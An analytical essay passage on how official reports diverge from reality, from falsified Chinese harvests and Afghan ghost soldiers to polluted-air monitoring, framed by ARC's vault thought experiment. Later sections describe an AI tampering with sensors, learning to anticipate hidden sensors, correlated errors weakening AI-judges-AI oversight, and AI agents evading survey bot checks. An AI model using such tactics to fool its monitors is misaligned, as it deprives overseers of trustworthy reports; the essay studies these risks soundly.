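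Watson and Pauly built a statistical model that predicted catches from factors such as water depth and plankton growth. It did well in most of the world, but for China's own waters in 1999 it predicted about 5.5 million tonnes, while the official figure was 10.1 million. Down To Earth's *Fishy depictions* notes that these waters make up about 1% of the world's waters but accounted for 40% of the difference between reported and corrected catches.

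Local officials benefited from the gap between reported and actual production, because they supplied the production figures and were promoted for increasing production. Checks on the figures were weak. One person who handled them told Newsweek (2002) that his office often phoned local agencies to ask whether their numbers were real. The agencies said yes, and the office had no proof either way.

In 1998 the central government announced a policy of zero growth in the catch, partly to remove officials' incentive to exaggerate. The reported catch was 14.97 million tonnes that year, 14.98 million in 1999 and 14.78 million in 2000. Strict limits on fishing could also have stopped the growth, but it is at least suspicious that the reported catch stopped growing as soon as officials no longer earned credit for increases.

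The false trend probably did its main damage outside China. Tony Pitcher, who directed the research centre where Watson and Pauly worked, argues in the foreword to the study by Watson and colleagues that a visible fall in the world catch would probably have alerted people almost a decade earlier that fisheries were being depleted. But the FAO's head of fisheries data told Science News, in *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*, that the errors mattered mainly for China's own coast, because the country exported little food fish. His point about trade is fair, but it doesn't address the complaint that the world total had reassured people who should have been worried.

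This correction is also less certain than the one for Chinese grain, because nobody has checked it against a direct measurement of the catch. *Marine seafood production via intense exploitation and cultivation in China* (2020) objects that the model left out how hard each country fished, although China has the world's most powerful fishing fleet. Heavy fishing can also remove large predators and leave more small fish to catch, so China's waters might yield far more than the model predicted. These objections cast doubt on the size of the exaggeration, but there is still evidence that officials had a reason to exaggerate and that hardly anyone checked. China itself later cut its official fisheries output for 2006 by more than a tenth.

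Later work found a large error in the opposite direction. Pauly and Zeller (2016), in *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported*, added estimates for fishing that countries leave out of their reports. They estimated that the world catch peaked at 130 million tonnes in 1996, when the official total was 86 million. *Official figures gravely underplay fish catch* explains that most countries report on industrial fleets and neglect small boats and people who fish for their own families. The official total was therefore too low, even if China's part of it was too high. After 1996 the reconstructed catch fell by 1.2 million tonnes a year, about three times as fast as the official one. Fifteen years of research greatly changed the estimate of the world catch, but it still supported the conclusion that official figures had hidden a decline.

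### A hospital that met its goals

Stafford Hospital, like the imaginary hospital, changed its waiting times and moved its doctors to the patients who counted. Between 2005 and 2009, some of its patients lay for hours in soiled sheets, went without help to eat, or could not reach the water beside their beds. The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries into the hospital, and the second, a public inquiry, reported in February 2013. He found that the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, had put waiting-time targets, balanced books and its application for "foundation trust" status ahead of patient care.

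Foundation status gave a trust more freedom from government control and was a mark of success for its managers. To get its finances in order, the trust set out to save £10 million in 2006–07 and cut more than 150 posts. Its application for foundation status succeeded in February 2008. By then the hospital's death rate had been public for almost a year. In 2005–06, 127 patients had died for every 100 deaths expected from a national comparison that accounted for patients' ages and illnesses. The trust's managers blamed the high figure on the way clerks had coded patients' conditions.

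Bad coding can distort a mortality ratio, so the ratio is weaker evidence of actual conditions than a recount of a harvest. Newspapers reported that between 400 and 1,200 more patients had died than expected, but Francis warned against treating any such number as a count of deaths that better care would have prevented. The evidence of neglect came mainly from patients, their families and staff.

Emergency department managers worried about a national rule that patients should wait no more than four hours. Doctors left seriously ill patients to treat people with minor complaints who had waited nearly four hours. A nurse told the public inquiry that senior colleagues had instructed her to falsify waiting times. But the worst suffering was on the wards, where no target applied, so accurate waiting times would not have helped those patients.

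Relatives campaigned outside the hospital while the Healthcare Commission, which regulated standards of care, noticed the death rates. The Commission opened an investigation in March 2008, weeks after another regulator had approved the trust's new status, and published a damning report a year later. The investigation began about three years after the start of the period that Francis examined, and the public learned its findings after about four.

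### Soldiers on the payroll

The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021. In July, President Biden had said that the Afghan government had 300,000 well-equipped troops to face about 75,000 Taliban fighters. That same month the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American auditor that Congress created in 2008, published an official count of 300,699 Afghan soldiers and police.

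Khalid Payenda, who resigned as Afghanistan's finance minister days before the collapse, later said that most of these men had not existed and that the official count might have been six times the real one, which would leave about 50,000. Commanders kept deserters and dead men on the rolls as "ghost soldiers" and collected their pay. Payenda's figure is a rough guide at best, because he had reason to blame the army and nobody can now check the count. But the practice is beyond doubt. In 2017 the United States stopped paying about 30,000 suspected ghost soldiers. Two years later a new payroll system lowered the reported strength by more than 50,000, although by 2021 it was back above 300,000.

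The Afghan commanders made money, and American officers and officials, who had spent close to $90 billion on the Afghan forces, got evidence that their plan was working. The Americans also rated the units they had trained, and in 2010 SIGAR found that these ratings overstated what the units could do. The military brought in a new rating system, but its highest grade later changed from "independent" to "independent with advisors", which made it easier to reach.

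An accurate headcount would not have saved the Afghan government. In its later study of the collapse, SIGAR gave the most weight to the American decision to withdraw, which took away air support and repair crews and persuaded many soldiers that the war was lost. Real soldiers surrendered too. Even an accurate troop count would have been a poor proxy for the army's strength, because it would not have shown whether the soldiers would fight.

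China's top leaders may not have known that their figures were false, but leaders in Washington had every chance to know. SIGAR's first findings came at least eleven years before the fall of Kabul, and the figure remained in use even though anyone could download the public reports that raised doubts about it.

### Which way did the reports fail?

All five ways for reports and conditions to part appear somewhere in these cases, usually several at once.

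| Case | Falsified records | Fooled measurements | Captured measurers | Redefinition | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese grain | Invented yields | Staged tours for visiting leaders | Local leaders controlled the statistics offices | Little sign of it | Officials reported harvests but not hunger |
| World fish catch | Exaggerated Chinese catches | Little sign of it | Officials supplied the figures that earned them promotion | Little sign of it | Small boats and illegal fishing left out |
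| Stafford Hospital | Altered waiting times | Patients moved to another unit to stop the clock | Regulators relied heavily on the trust's account of itself | Disputed coding of patients' conditions | Basic nursing on the wards |
| Afghan forces | Ghost soldiers | Full units that would not fight | Trainers rated their own trainees | An easier top grade | Morale and supply got less attention than numbers |

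Every row includes falsified records, but they did not always do the most harm. At Stafford, the harm came mainly from neglect. The Afghan payroll and Chinese fish catch figures look like ordinary padding, in which many people each added a little for money or promotion. None of them needed to be clever or to understand the whole system.

The Chinese grain reports are the closest match to the diamond-vault story. Mao and his colleagues had little to go on except what officials sent them. The government had closed the private grain markets, where rising prices would have revealed the shortage, and newspapers reported only successes. Favorable reports advanced an official's career, and unfavorable ones damaged it. As in the vault story, somebody had the facts. The director of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial colleagues to report whatever pleased their leaders, but to keep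 the real figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

Even so, the tricks were crude enough that anyone who walked through a village in Xinyang could have seen that people were starving, and anyone who called the roll at an Afghan outpost could have counted the men. ARC worried about a harder problem, a false picture so good that no inspection the vault's owners could carry out would expose it. These four cases are strong evidence that institutions pursue proxies at the expense of what the proxies are meant to measure, and that leaders can rely on a false picture for years. They are only weak evidence for ARC's harder problem, because in each case someone with the time and authority to look could have found out a great deal.

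### The cases nobody knows about

All four are also cases that came to light, which limits what anyone can learn from them about how often such gaps occur or how long they last. Suppose 100 false reports begin in some period. Forty come to light, after four years on average, and the other 60 never do. A historian would find the 40 cases and conclude that false reports last about four years. The historian would find the same record if those 40 had been the only false reports, so no one could tell from known scandals whether the other 60 existed.

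The known cases may also exaggerate the harm. When a gap between reports and conditions ends in famine or defeat, officials and historians investigate it. If the gap closes because a new director corrects the figures, or because conditions improve until the report is true, it probably leaves no trace outside internal files. The undiscovered cases could therefore have lasted longer than the known ones, done less harm, or both.

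The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales partly solved this problem for company accounts in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). When the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, all of its clients had to find new auditors and came under close scrutiny, whether or not anybody suspected them. More frauds came to light among these companies than among others. From the difference, the economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected.

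Governments could learn something similar about their own statistics by choosing a few reports at random each year and investigating them as thoroughly as they would a scandal. The result would still be a minimum, because even thorough investigations can miss tampering. Dyck, Morse and Zingales had to assume that the extra scrutiny exposed nearly all the fraud, and random investigations would rest on the same assumption. That is reasonable for altered waiting times and invented soldiers, but not for the kind of tampering ARC had in mind, which careful inspectors would also miss.

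### When reality breaks through

In three of the four cases, hunger, deaths and defeat showed that the reports were false, which audits had not done. Invented grain could not feed people, and ghost soldiers could not hold a city. Such visible consequences are a real protection against false reports, but the machines at the end of Christiano's second story remove it by controlling every record and stopping anyone who interferes. Mao's officials and the Afghan commanders had far less power. They could delay bad news for years, but they could not stop Liu from visiting Hunan or the Taliban from taking Kabul.

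The protection is also slow and unfair. China's famine struck the countryside while the cities kept receiving grain, so the people who read the reports were among the last to learn from experience that they were false. The truth may also come too late to act on. The Chinese government could still import grain in 1961, but the Afghan government discovered that its army was weak only as it was being overthrown.

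The exaggeration of world fish catches lasted about fifteen years, with no fallen city or famine to expose it. Two scientists then inferred it from a model whose accuracy other researchers still dispute. People may never notice slow damage to something they don't see directly. A Chinese fisherman working through those years would have noticed mainly that the cutlassfish were getting smaller.

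## Do many separate measurers make a false picture harder to keep up?

In 1959 every figure on China's harvest went up through the same chain of officials, each of whom gained from a bigger number. For years the world's figures on China's fish catch came from officials with much the same incentive. Other measurers might have exposed both errors sooner, but only if they did not depend on those officials, so the independence of measurers matters more than their number.

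### Ten measurers and one source

If ten measurers each have an independent 20% chance of exposing a false picture, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At least one therefore exposes it about 89% of the time, compared with 20% for a single measurer.

Now add a 30% chance that all ten depend on one corrupted source. They might be ten newspapers that take their hospital figures from the same ministry database. If someone has falsified the database, all ten fail together, which is a *common-cause failure*. With *n* measurers, a chance *p* that each exposes the picture, and a chance *c* of a corrupted common source,

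chance of exposure = (1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

For the ten newspapers this is 0.7 × 0.89, or 62%.

| Measurers | Chance of exposure if independent | Chance with a 30% risk of a corrupted common source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 70% |

Adding measurers never raises the last column above 70%. A country with ten measurers would gain 7 points by doubling that number. Halving the risk of a common source instead would raise the chance of exposure to 76%.

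The common source also makes the absence of an alarm weaker evidence that the picture is true. Suppose one picture in ten is false and measurers never raise false alarms. If ten independent measurers all find nothing, the chance that the picture is false drops from 10% to about 1%. With the common source, it drops only to 4%, and even if a thousand measurers found nothing, it would stay above 3%.

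All these figures assume that people believe a single dissenter. If they wait until three of the ten measurers object, the chance of exposure falls from 89% to 32%, even when all ten are independent. People have reason to wait, because a single objection may be a mistake. If each measurer wrongly objects to 2% of true pictures, about 18% of true pictures will draw at least one objection, but only about 0.1% will draw three or more. One dissenter with evidence that others can check is therefore more useful than several who only disagree.

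The 30% is invented, and in practice hardly anyone knows the real figure. People usually discover a common source after it has failed.

### Lights and air

Places with more economic activity tend to look brighter in satellite photographs taken at night. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared this light with the growth that governments reported. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did. From the difference, Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy whose economy grew by 4% a year would report 5.4%. After 20 years, its official figures would show an economy 2.9 times its original size, when the true figure was 2.2 times.

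The inference requires light to track output in the same way under both kinds of government. It might not, for example if autocracies have more heavy industry or bring electricity to villages at a different pace. Martinez allowed for many such differences and the gap remained. It was also wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, a version from April 2018, includes years of low growth and the run-up to elections among its examples. Differences in industry or electrification would not explain that timing, so exaggeration is the better explanation. But the 35% is an average over many countries and years, so it can't show that a particular government lied about a particular year.

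Governments could not interfere with the satellites as they can with their own statisticians. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the Soviet government executed the civil servants who ran its 1937 census because it disliked their findings.

Scientists exposed another false report by measuring the air. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas once used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end production by 2010, and they reported that they had. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed in *Nature* that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Emissions had apparently risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter. Old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain the increase, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

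In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind sometimes carries air from the Chinese mainland. From the weather and the pulses of gas that reached the stations, they calculated that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. China moved against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

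This case is about as good as separate measurement gets. No foam maker could alter the air over another country, and a government that doubted the American figures could compare them with those from a separate international network. Still, about six years passed between the rise in emissions and the first paper. Rigby and colleagues could not say where the rest of the gas came from, because large parts of the world had no station close enough to pick up local emissions. A satellite can record a hospital's lights, but many conditions, such as whether anyone has brought the patients water, leave no trace that a distant instrument can detect.

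### Who pays the auditor?

An inspector has to go inside a hospital or a factory to check it, and usually someone inside has to let them in. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its auditor. Gujarat had plenty of auditors, but a factory that disliked one auditor's readings could hire another.

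Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For two years, at about half of 473 factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories responded by polluting less. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules during the experiment and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so they evidently already knew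 how to take a correct reading.

In the arithmetic above, the old system had a *c* close to 1, because a second auditor hired on the same terms would have had the same reason to report the same answer. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they could not separate the effects. Random assignment and central pay removed a reason to lie, while repeated measurements made lying riskier. A government that adopted only random assignment and central pay might see less improvement.

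### Who runs the instrument?

Automatic monitoring removes the measurer's incentive to please a customer. Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution, and local officials' careers depended partly on the results. Between 2012 and 2014, the central government introduced monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing. Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu compared reports from just before and just after each change in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, jumped by 35% and stayed up. Satellite data showed no matching jump in pollution, so the earlier reports had been too low.

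People acted on the new figures. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the monitors arrived, which suggests that the old figures had led some people to breathe dirty air without protection.

Local officials soon found that they could not edit the readings but could still reach the monitors. In 2016 officials in Xi'an got into a monitoring station and stuffed cotton gauze into its air intakes, which corrupted the readings. The national monitoring centre noticed that the data looked wrong, and a court later sent seven people to prison. Other cities parked water cannons near their stations to wash dust out of the air around the sensors. Those readings were accurate, but only for air that few people breathed. In January 2018 one of these water cannons coated a government building in Shizuishan with ice.

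Automation was still a large improvement. Blocking a sensor takes repeated visits, and its readings may stop matching those of nearby sensors, whereas a clerk can change a month of figures at a desk in an afternoon. It also helped that the centre received the data directly and did not want Xi'an's figures to look better than they were. If Beijing had wanted a false national average, the same network would have made it easier to produce one, because every reading ended up in one place.

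### ARC's case against relying on sensors

The vault's owners could also install more sensors. Christiano and colleagues considered using many cameras that monitor one another, so that a system would have to tamper with all of them at once. They thought this sensible but gave two reasons not to rely on it. First, it might stop working against a sufficiently capable system with a sufficiently complicated plan, and nobody could know in advance when that would happen. Second, it would be dangerous and unstable, because the owners would keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from their own security system, which would still be searching for ways to fool them and withholding information.

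A cleverer idea is to hold some sensors back. The owners train the system to predict one camera's footage, but also install microphones and seismographs whose readings they never ask it to predict. People check the data from all the sensors before labelling an episode, so they may catch tampering that the camera footage doesn't reveal. The reporter then learns from these better labels.

In a post on several proposals of this kind, the Alignment Research Center described how this could fail. As the labels improved, the human simulator, the reporter that outputs what a person would believe, could improve with them. It would predict the readings of every sensor, including the hidden ones, and then predict what a person who saw them all would conclude. This might take little extra computation, because the system could detect the hidden sensors or infer their positions from the owners' past actions.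 Where a sensor's presence was uncertain, the system could treat it as present.

A reader of the post replied that the owners control the system's training data, so if all of it predated the new sensors, the system would be unlikely to learn to account for those particular ones. This seems right for a system that stops learning after training, but less so for one that keeps learning while it runs the building. ARC claimed only that the failure was possible, so the reply and the counterexample can both be correct.

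Some tampering might defeat every sensor. ARC imagined a room in which tiny machines have taken objects apart and replaced them with imitations. If a suspicious owner breaks an egg, the machines make a cracking sound and produce a yolk. The owners could run new experiments afterwards, but they may need an AI to design them, and an AI that can reveal tampering can also stage it. If staging convincing evidence in an untouched vault takes 100 steps, and an experiment finds evidence in 10, the tampering is probably real. But if a system hid its tampering so well that finding the evidence took 150 steps, the vault would look cleaner than an untouched one.

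### Do rival owners make a difference?

ARC's argument about hidden sensors applies to society wherever people can foresee how others will measure them. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the official laboratory test and reduce their emissions during it. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. The road test exposed the cheating because the company's engineers had prepared only for the laboratory.

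In the vault story, sensors are unusually easy to anticipate because they all belong to the same owners, and the one system facing them may learn about them all. By contrast, a foam maker in Shandong probably never thought about a measuring station on Jeju Island. Separate owners choose different instruments for different reasons and keep different secrets, so anyone who wants to deceive them all has to understand each one.

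Rivals also want to find the error. From 2008 the American embassy in Beijing published hourly readings of PM2.5, an especially harmful kind of fine particle that China's official air reports then left out. In 2012 a Chinese official told foreign embassies to stop publishing such readings. The embassy continued, and China began to publish its own PM2.5 figures for major cities. The embassy's single monitor could not measure the whole country's air, but it made it hard for officials to keep leaving PM2.5 out of their reports.

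However, a rival measures for its own purposes and may stop when measuring no longer serves them. In March 2025 the US State Department stopped publishing live readings from its embassies and blamed its budget. Rivals may also prefer to collude with one another or with the people they are supposed to measure.

ARC's first reason therefore has much less force against today's governments and companies than against the system in the vault. No ministry can fool every satellite, foreign laboratory and opposition party at once. The first reason would regain its force if one actor became far more capable than all its measurers, as the machines do in Christiano's 2021 story, where hundreds of cameras fail together. The second reason applies to today's governments and companies more easily. A country can keep tax and food inspectors indefinitely, but each new check costs money and usually reduces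 privacy, and a country that has to keep adding checks is not becoming more trustworthy.

Rivals can also lose their independence without agreeing to anything. A health ministry, an opposition party and a newspaper might each use an AI system to search hospital records for falsified waiting times. If the three systems overlook the same things, a falsified record that gets past one will get past the others, even though rival organizations run the searches.

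### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, despite no announced connection between the two.

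Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been rightly rejected, but applying to more employers did little to help those the models misjudged.

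The problem gets worse when one AI system checks another, because the checker cannot catch mistakes it shares. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family correct, but only 67% of those from another company's more capable model. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the smaller model scored 41% and the more capable one 51%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also found that, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

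Later work put a number on what such a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The standard of correctness was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the panel is worth

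effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Nine judges are worth nine votes if the correlation between them, *r*, is 0, and only one vote if it is 1. The measured correlation was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes.

The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of the pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. With independent judges of the same quality, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent judges would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. These pairs are the common-cause failures from the earlier arithmetic. On about 29 of those 51 pairs, the models all gave the same wrong answer, so someone who saw only the votes would have had no reason to doubt it.

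People did better, with the equivalent of four to nearly six votes. But Kohli estimated this by drawing answers at random from the pool of human responses rather than following particular people. Members of a real panel may share habits that random draws would hide, so the comparison probably overstates the human advantage.

Several other studies from 2026 point the same way:

| Study | Task | Finding |
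|---|---|---|
| Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* | Judging how sentences relate | 32 models are worth about two votes |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) | Forecasting | Ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 forecasters |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Legal questions | Models that fail a question pick the same wrong answer 87% of the time |

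The Colombian test also shows that a majority vote can discard many correct answers. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. A reader who had only the votes could not tell which dissenting model to trust. In law, a model might at least cite a statute that somebody can look up.

Asking models to look for contradictions helps only with some errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if every model holds the same false belief and reasons from it consistently, there is no contradiction to find.

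It may be possible to reduce the correlation between judges' mistakes. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with individually weaker judges whose mistakes were less like everyone else's. The panels' measured diversity rose by 25 to 56%, and their accuracy rose slightly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), removing one cluster of similar judges corrected 47% of the verdicts that the majority had got wrong. But the experimenters already knew which verdicts were wrong, and someone who didn't know might remove the cluster that was right.

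### Better measurers with a common blind spot

Most of this evidence comes from questions with fixed answers and from superseded models. It concerns unintentional errors, whereas people often work to maintain a false picture. That probably makes shared weaknesses more dangerous, since someone who finds a falsified invoice that gets past one model can expect it to get past others. But none of these studies tested whether AI auditors from different companies miss the same frauds.

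AI could still improve the chance of exposure by making each measurer better. Suppose it doubles the chance that each one exposes a false picture, from 20% to 40%, but raises the risk of a common-cause failure from 30% to 50%. The chance of exposure then rises from 25% to 32% in a town with two measurers, but falls from 62% to 50% in a country with ten. With these numbers, AI helps places with up to four measurers and harms those with five or more. It would help most where hardly anybody checks now, and do the most harm where many people already check in different ways.

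It is less clear whether people's own judgment is converging on that of the models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

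Spiro then looked for the models' influence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, by comparing predictions on the same questions before and after the release of ChatGPT. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but this was explained by their movement towards the truth. With only 179 questions, the test had a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it could easily have missed a real one. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. People who know less about a subject may be more willing to copy the models.

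### Who is answering the survey?

Surveys are one of a country's best checks on official reports because they ask people directly about their own lives. The survey of crime victims, for example, helps show whether crime has fallen or the police have just recorded less of it. But surveys depend on people giving the answers. In Westwood (2025), *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, an AI system posing as a person passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

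That showed it was possible, but not how often it happened. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to 211 people in person and to respondents on seven online platforms. They used five tests that people rarely fail and AI agents often do. Of the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one. Online, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a panel drawn from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

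The five tests worked like separate measurers, since each could catch agents that the others missed. On one panel, the best test flagged 11.8% of respondents, and all five together flagged 19.6%. Some of those flagged may have been careless humans or humans who pasted in answers from elsewhere.

ARC's worry about foreseeable sensors applied here. Independent experts built six agents without knowing the tests, and the tests caught every one. Another expert, who knew the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that the tests never caught. It cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1, so nobody would use it to earn money. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) argue in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that this offers little comfort, because the cost of running AI agents has been falling quickly. Someone who wanted to change a poll's result might pay the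 $6.23 even now.

False respondents do not cancel out as the sample grows. People on the Mechanical Turk panel seemed much more tolerant of using AI to answer surveys than the people Zhang and colleagues met in person. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the suspected AI responses. Adding more respondents from the same panel would have made the wrong answer look more precise.

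Other researchers think the danger is overstated. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies found that fewer than 1% were probably not written by a person, though the figure for Mechanical Turk was about 16%. Prolific paid for the study, employed two of its authors and supplied the detection tool, which outsiders could not examine. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that Westwood and others exaggerate the danger. They disclose that one member of their own team works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

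Gujarat gives us reason to distrust a measurer that pays for its own audit. But Zhang and colleagues also found that Prolific did best of the seven platforms, with a failure rate not clearly different from that of people they had met in person. The two sides agree that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst. They disagree mainly about how far the problem extends to other platforms, and the answer could change within months.

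Checking that a respondent is a real person doesn't show where the answer came from. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons. But if many of them consulted the same chatbot, hundreds of verified people would have supplied something closer to one opinion.

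Sometimes the contamination is obvious. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care survey for which researchers expected around 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them. Someone who added three fake responses a day might have escaped notice. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest watching for answers that become too similar, because copies of one agent vary less than people do. This could reveal a problem even when each response looks normal, though a crisis that affects everyone might also make real answers more alike.

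Surveys can avoid most false respondents by interviewing people in person. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that false respondents are virtually absent from the face-to-face interviews of two long-running American surveys, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey. These surveys choose whom to approach, so an AI agent cannot volunteer. But face-to-face interviews are slow and expensive, and online panels became popular partly because they reached people whom interviewers missed.

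Online surveys could require proof of identity, eye tracking or video instead. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that these checks are also surveillance, and that undocumented workers and political minorities are among those most likely to refuse them. A survey that loses those respondents may keep out AI agents but still miss the people official reports are most likely to leave out.

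## Can competing actors produce a false picture without planning it?

A society has no single planner, like the one in the vault story, who can make all the parts of a trick fit together. A false picture can still form through selection, local bargains, or a shared interest in silence, even though rivals often have reason to expose each other's lies. Companies want each other's customers, ministries want each other's budgets, and AI systems work for owners who may be suing one another, so a lie that helps one of them often hurts another.

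Selection is the simplest way competing actors can produce a false picture without planning it. Suppose 100 charities each help 100 unemployed people a year into lasting jobs. Fifty of them count only jobs that last six months, and report 100. The other 50 count everyone who starts a job, and report 130. Each year the government stops funding the ten charities with the lowest figures, and ten new ones replace them, copying the methods of the charities with the highest figures. After five years every charity reports 130. The average report has risen from 115 to 130, although no more people have found lasting work and no charity has changed how it counts. A strict charity that helped 120 people into lasting jobs would also have lost its funding.

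A local bargain benefits two parties and harms someone who isn't there. A dairy wants a clean certificate, and the laboratory that tests its milk wants next year's contract. If the laboratory overlooks a bad sample, both are better off. Gujarat's factories and the auditors they hired were in a similar position. Five hundred dairies might each make such a bargain with a laboratory without knowing about the others. The health ministry would then add up the results and wrongly announce that the country's milk is safe.

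Competitors can share an interest in keeping a problem quiet. Suppose a builder used weak concrete in 400 houses. An owner who finds a crack can fill it and sell for £200,000. If the owner reports it, that house and the neighbours' houses will sell for only £120,000 once the news spreads. The estate agents compete for every sale, but they all lose money if the market collapses, and so do the banks that lent to the buyers. Each of them can keep quiet without talking to the others.

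| Route | Who has to communicate? | What does anyone have to intend? | What would stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Nobody | Nothing dishonest | Checking how the successful ones count |
| Local bargains | At most the two parties to each bargain | To please a client or get a certificate | Letting someone else choose the auditor |
| Shared silence | Nobody | To avoid a loss of one's own | One credible person who gains from the alarm |

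Silence looks the most fragile of the three. A tenant who fears the ceiling will collapse has a reason to speak, as does an insurer who would have to pay for the damage. Selection is harder to interrupt because there may be no secret for anyone to reveal.

### Processes that outlast their actors

In all three examples, a different charity, laboratory or homeowner could have played the same part. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) calls a process like this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. Such a process tends to reach the same result whichever actors carry out its steps, and to recover if one of them drops out. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will usually hurry to catch up. Persuading one friend not to go may be harder than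 changing the whole group's mind.

In Critch's main story, about a "production web", companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that don't fall behind. Automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. People receive many cheap goods, which makes harm hard to prove in court, because competition law judges companies largely by how consumers fare. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies are too well defended for anyone to stop them, and they eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

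Critch then retells the story in different ways. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Countries with looser rules boom, so the stricter ones relax theirs, and the story ends the same way. Competition produces this outcome by continually replacing slower producers with faster ones. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, therefore looks for explanations more in a market's structure, such as its monopolies, unions and regulators, than in the choices of particular firms.

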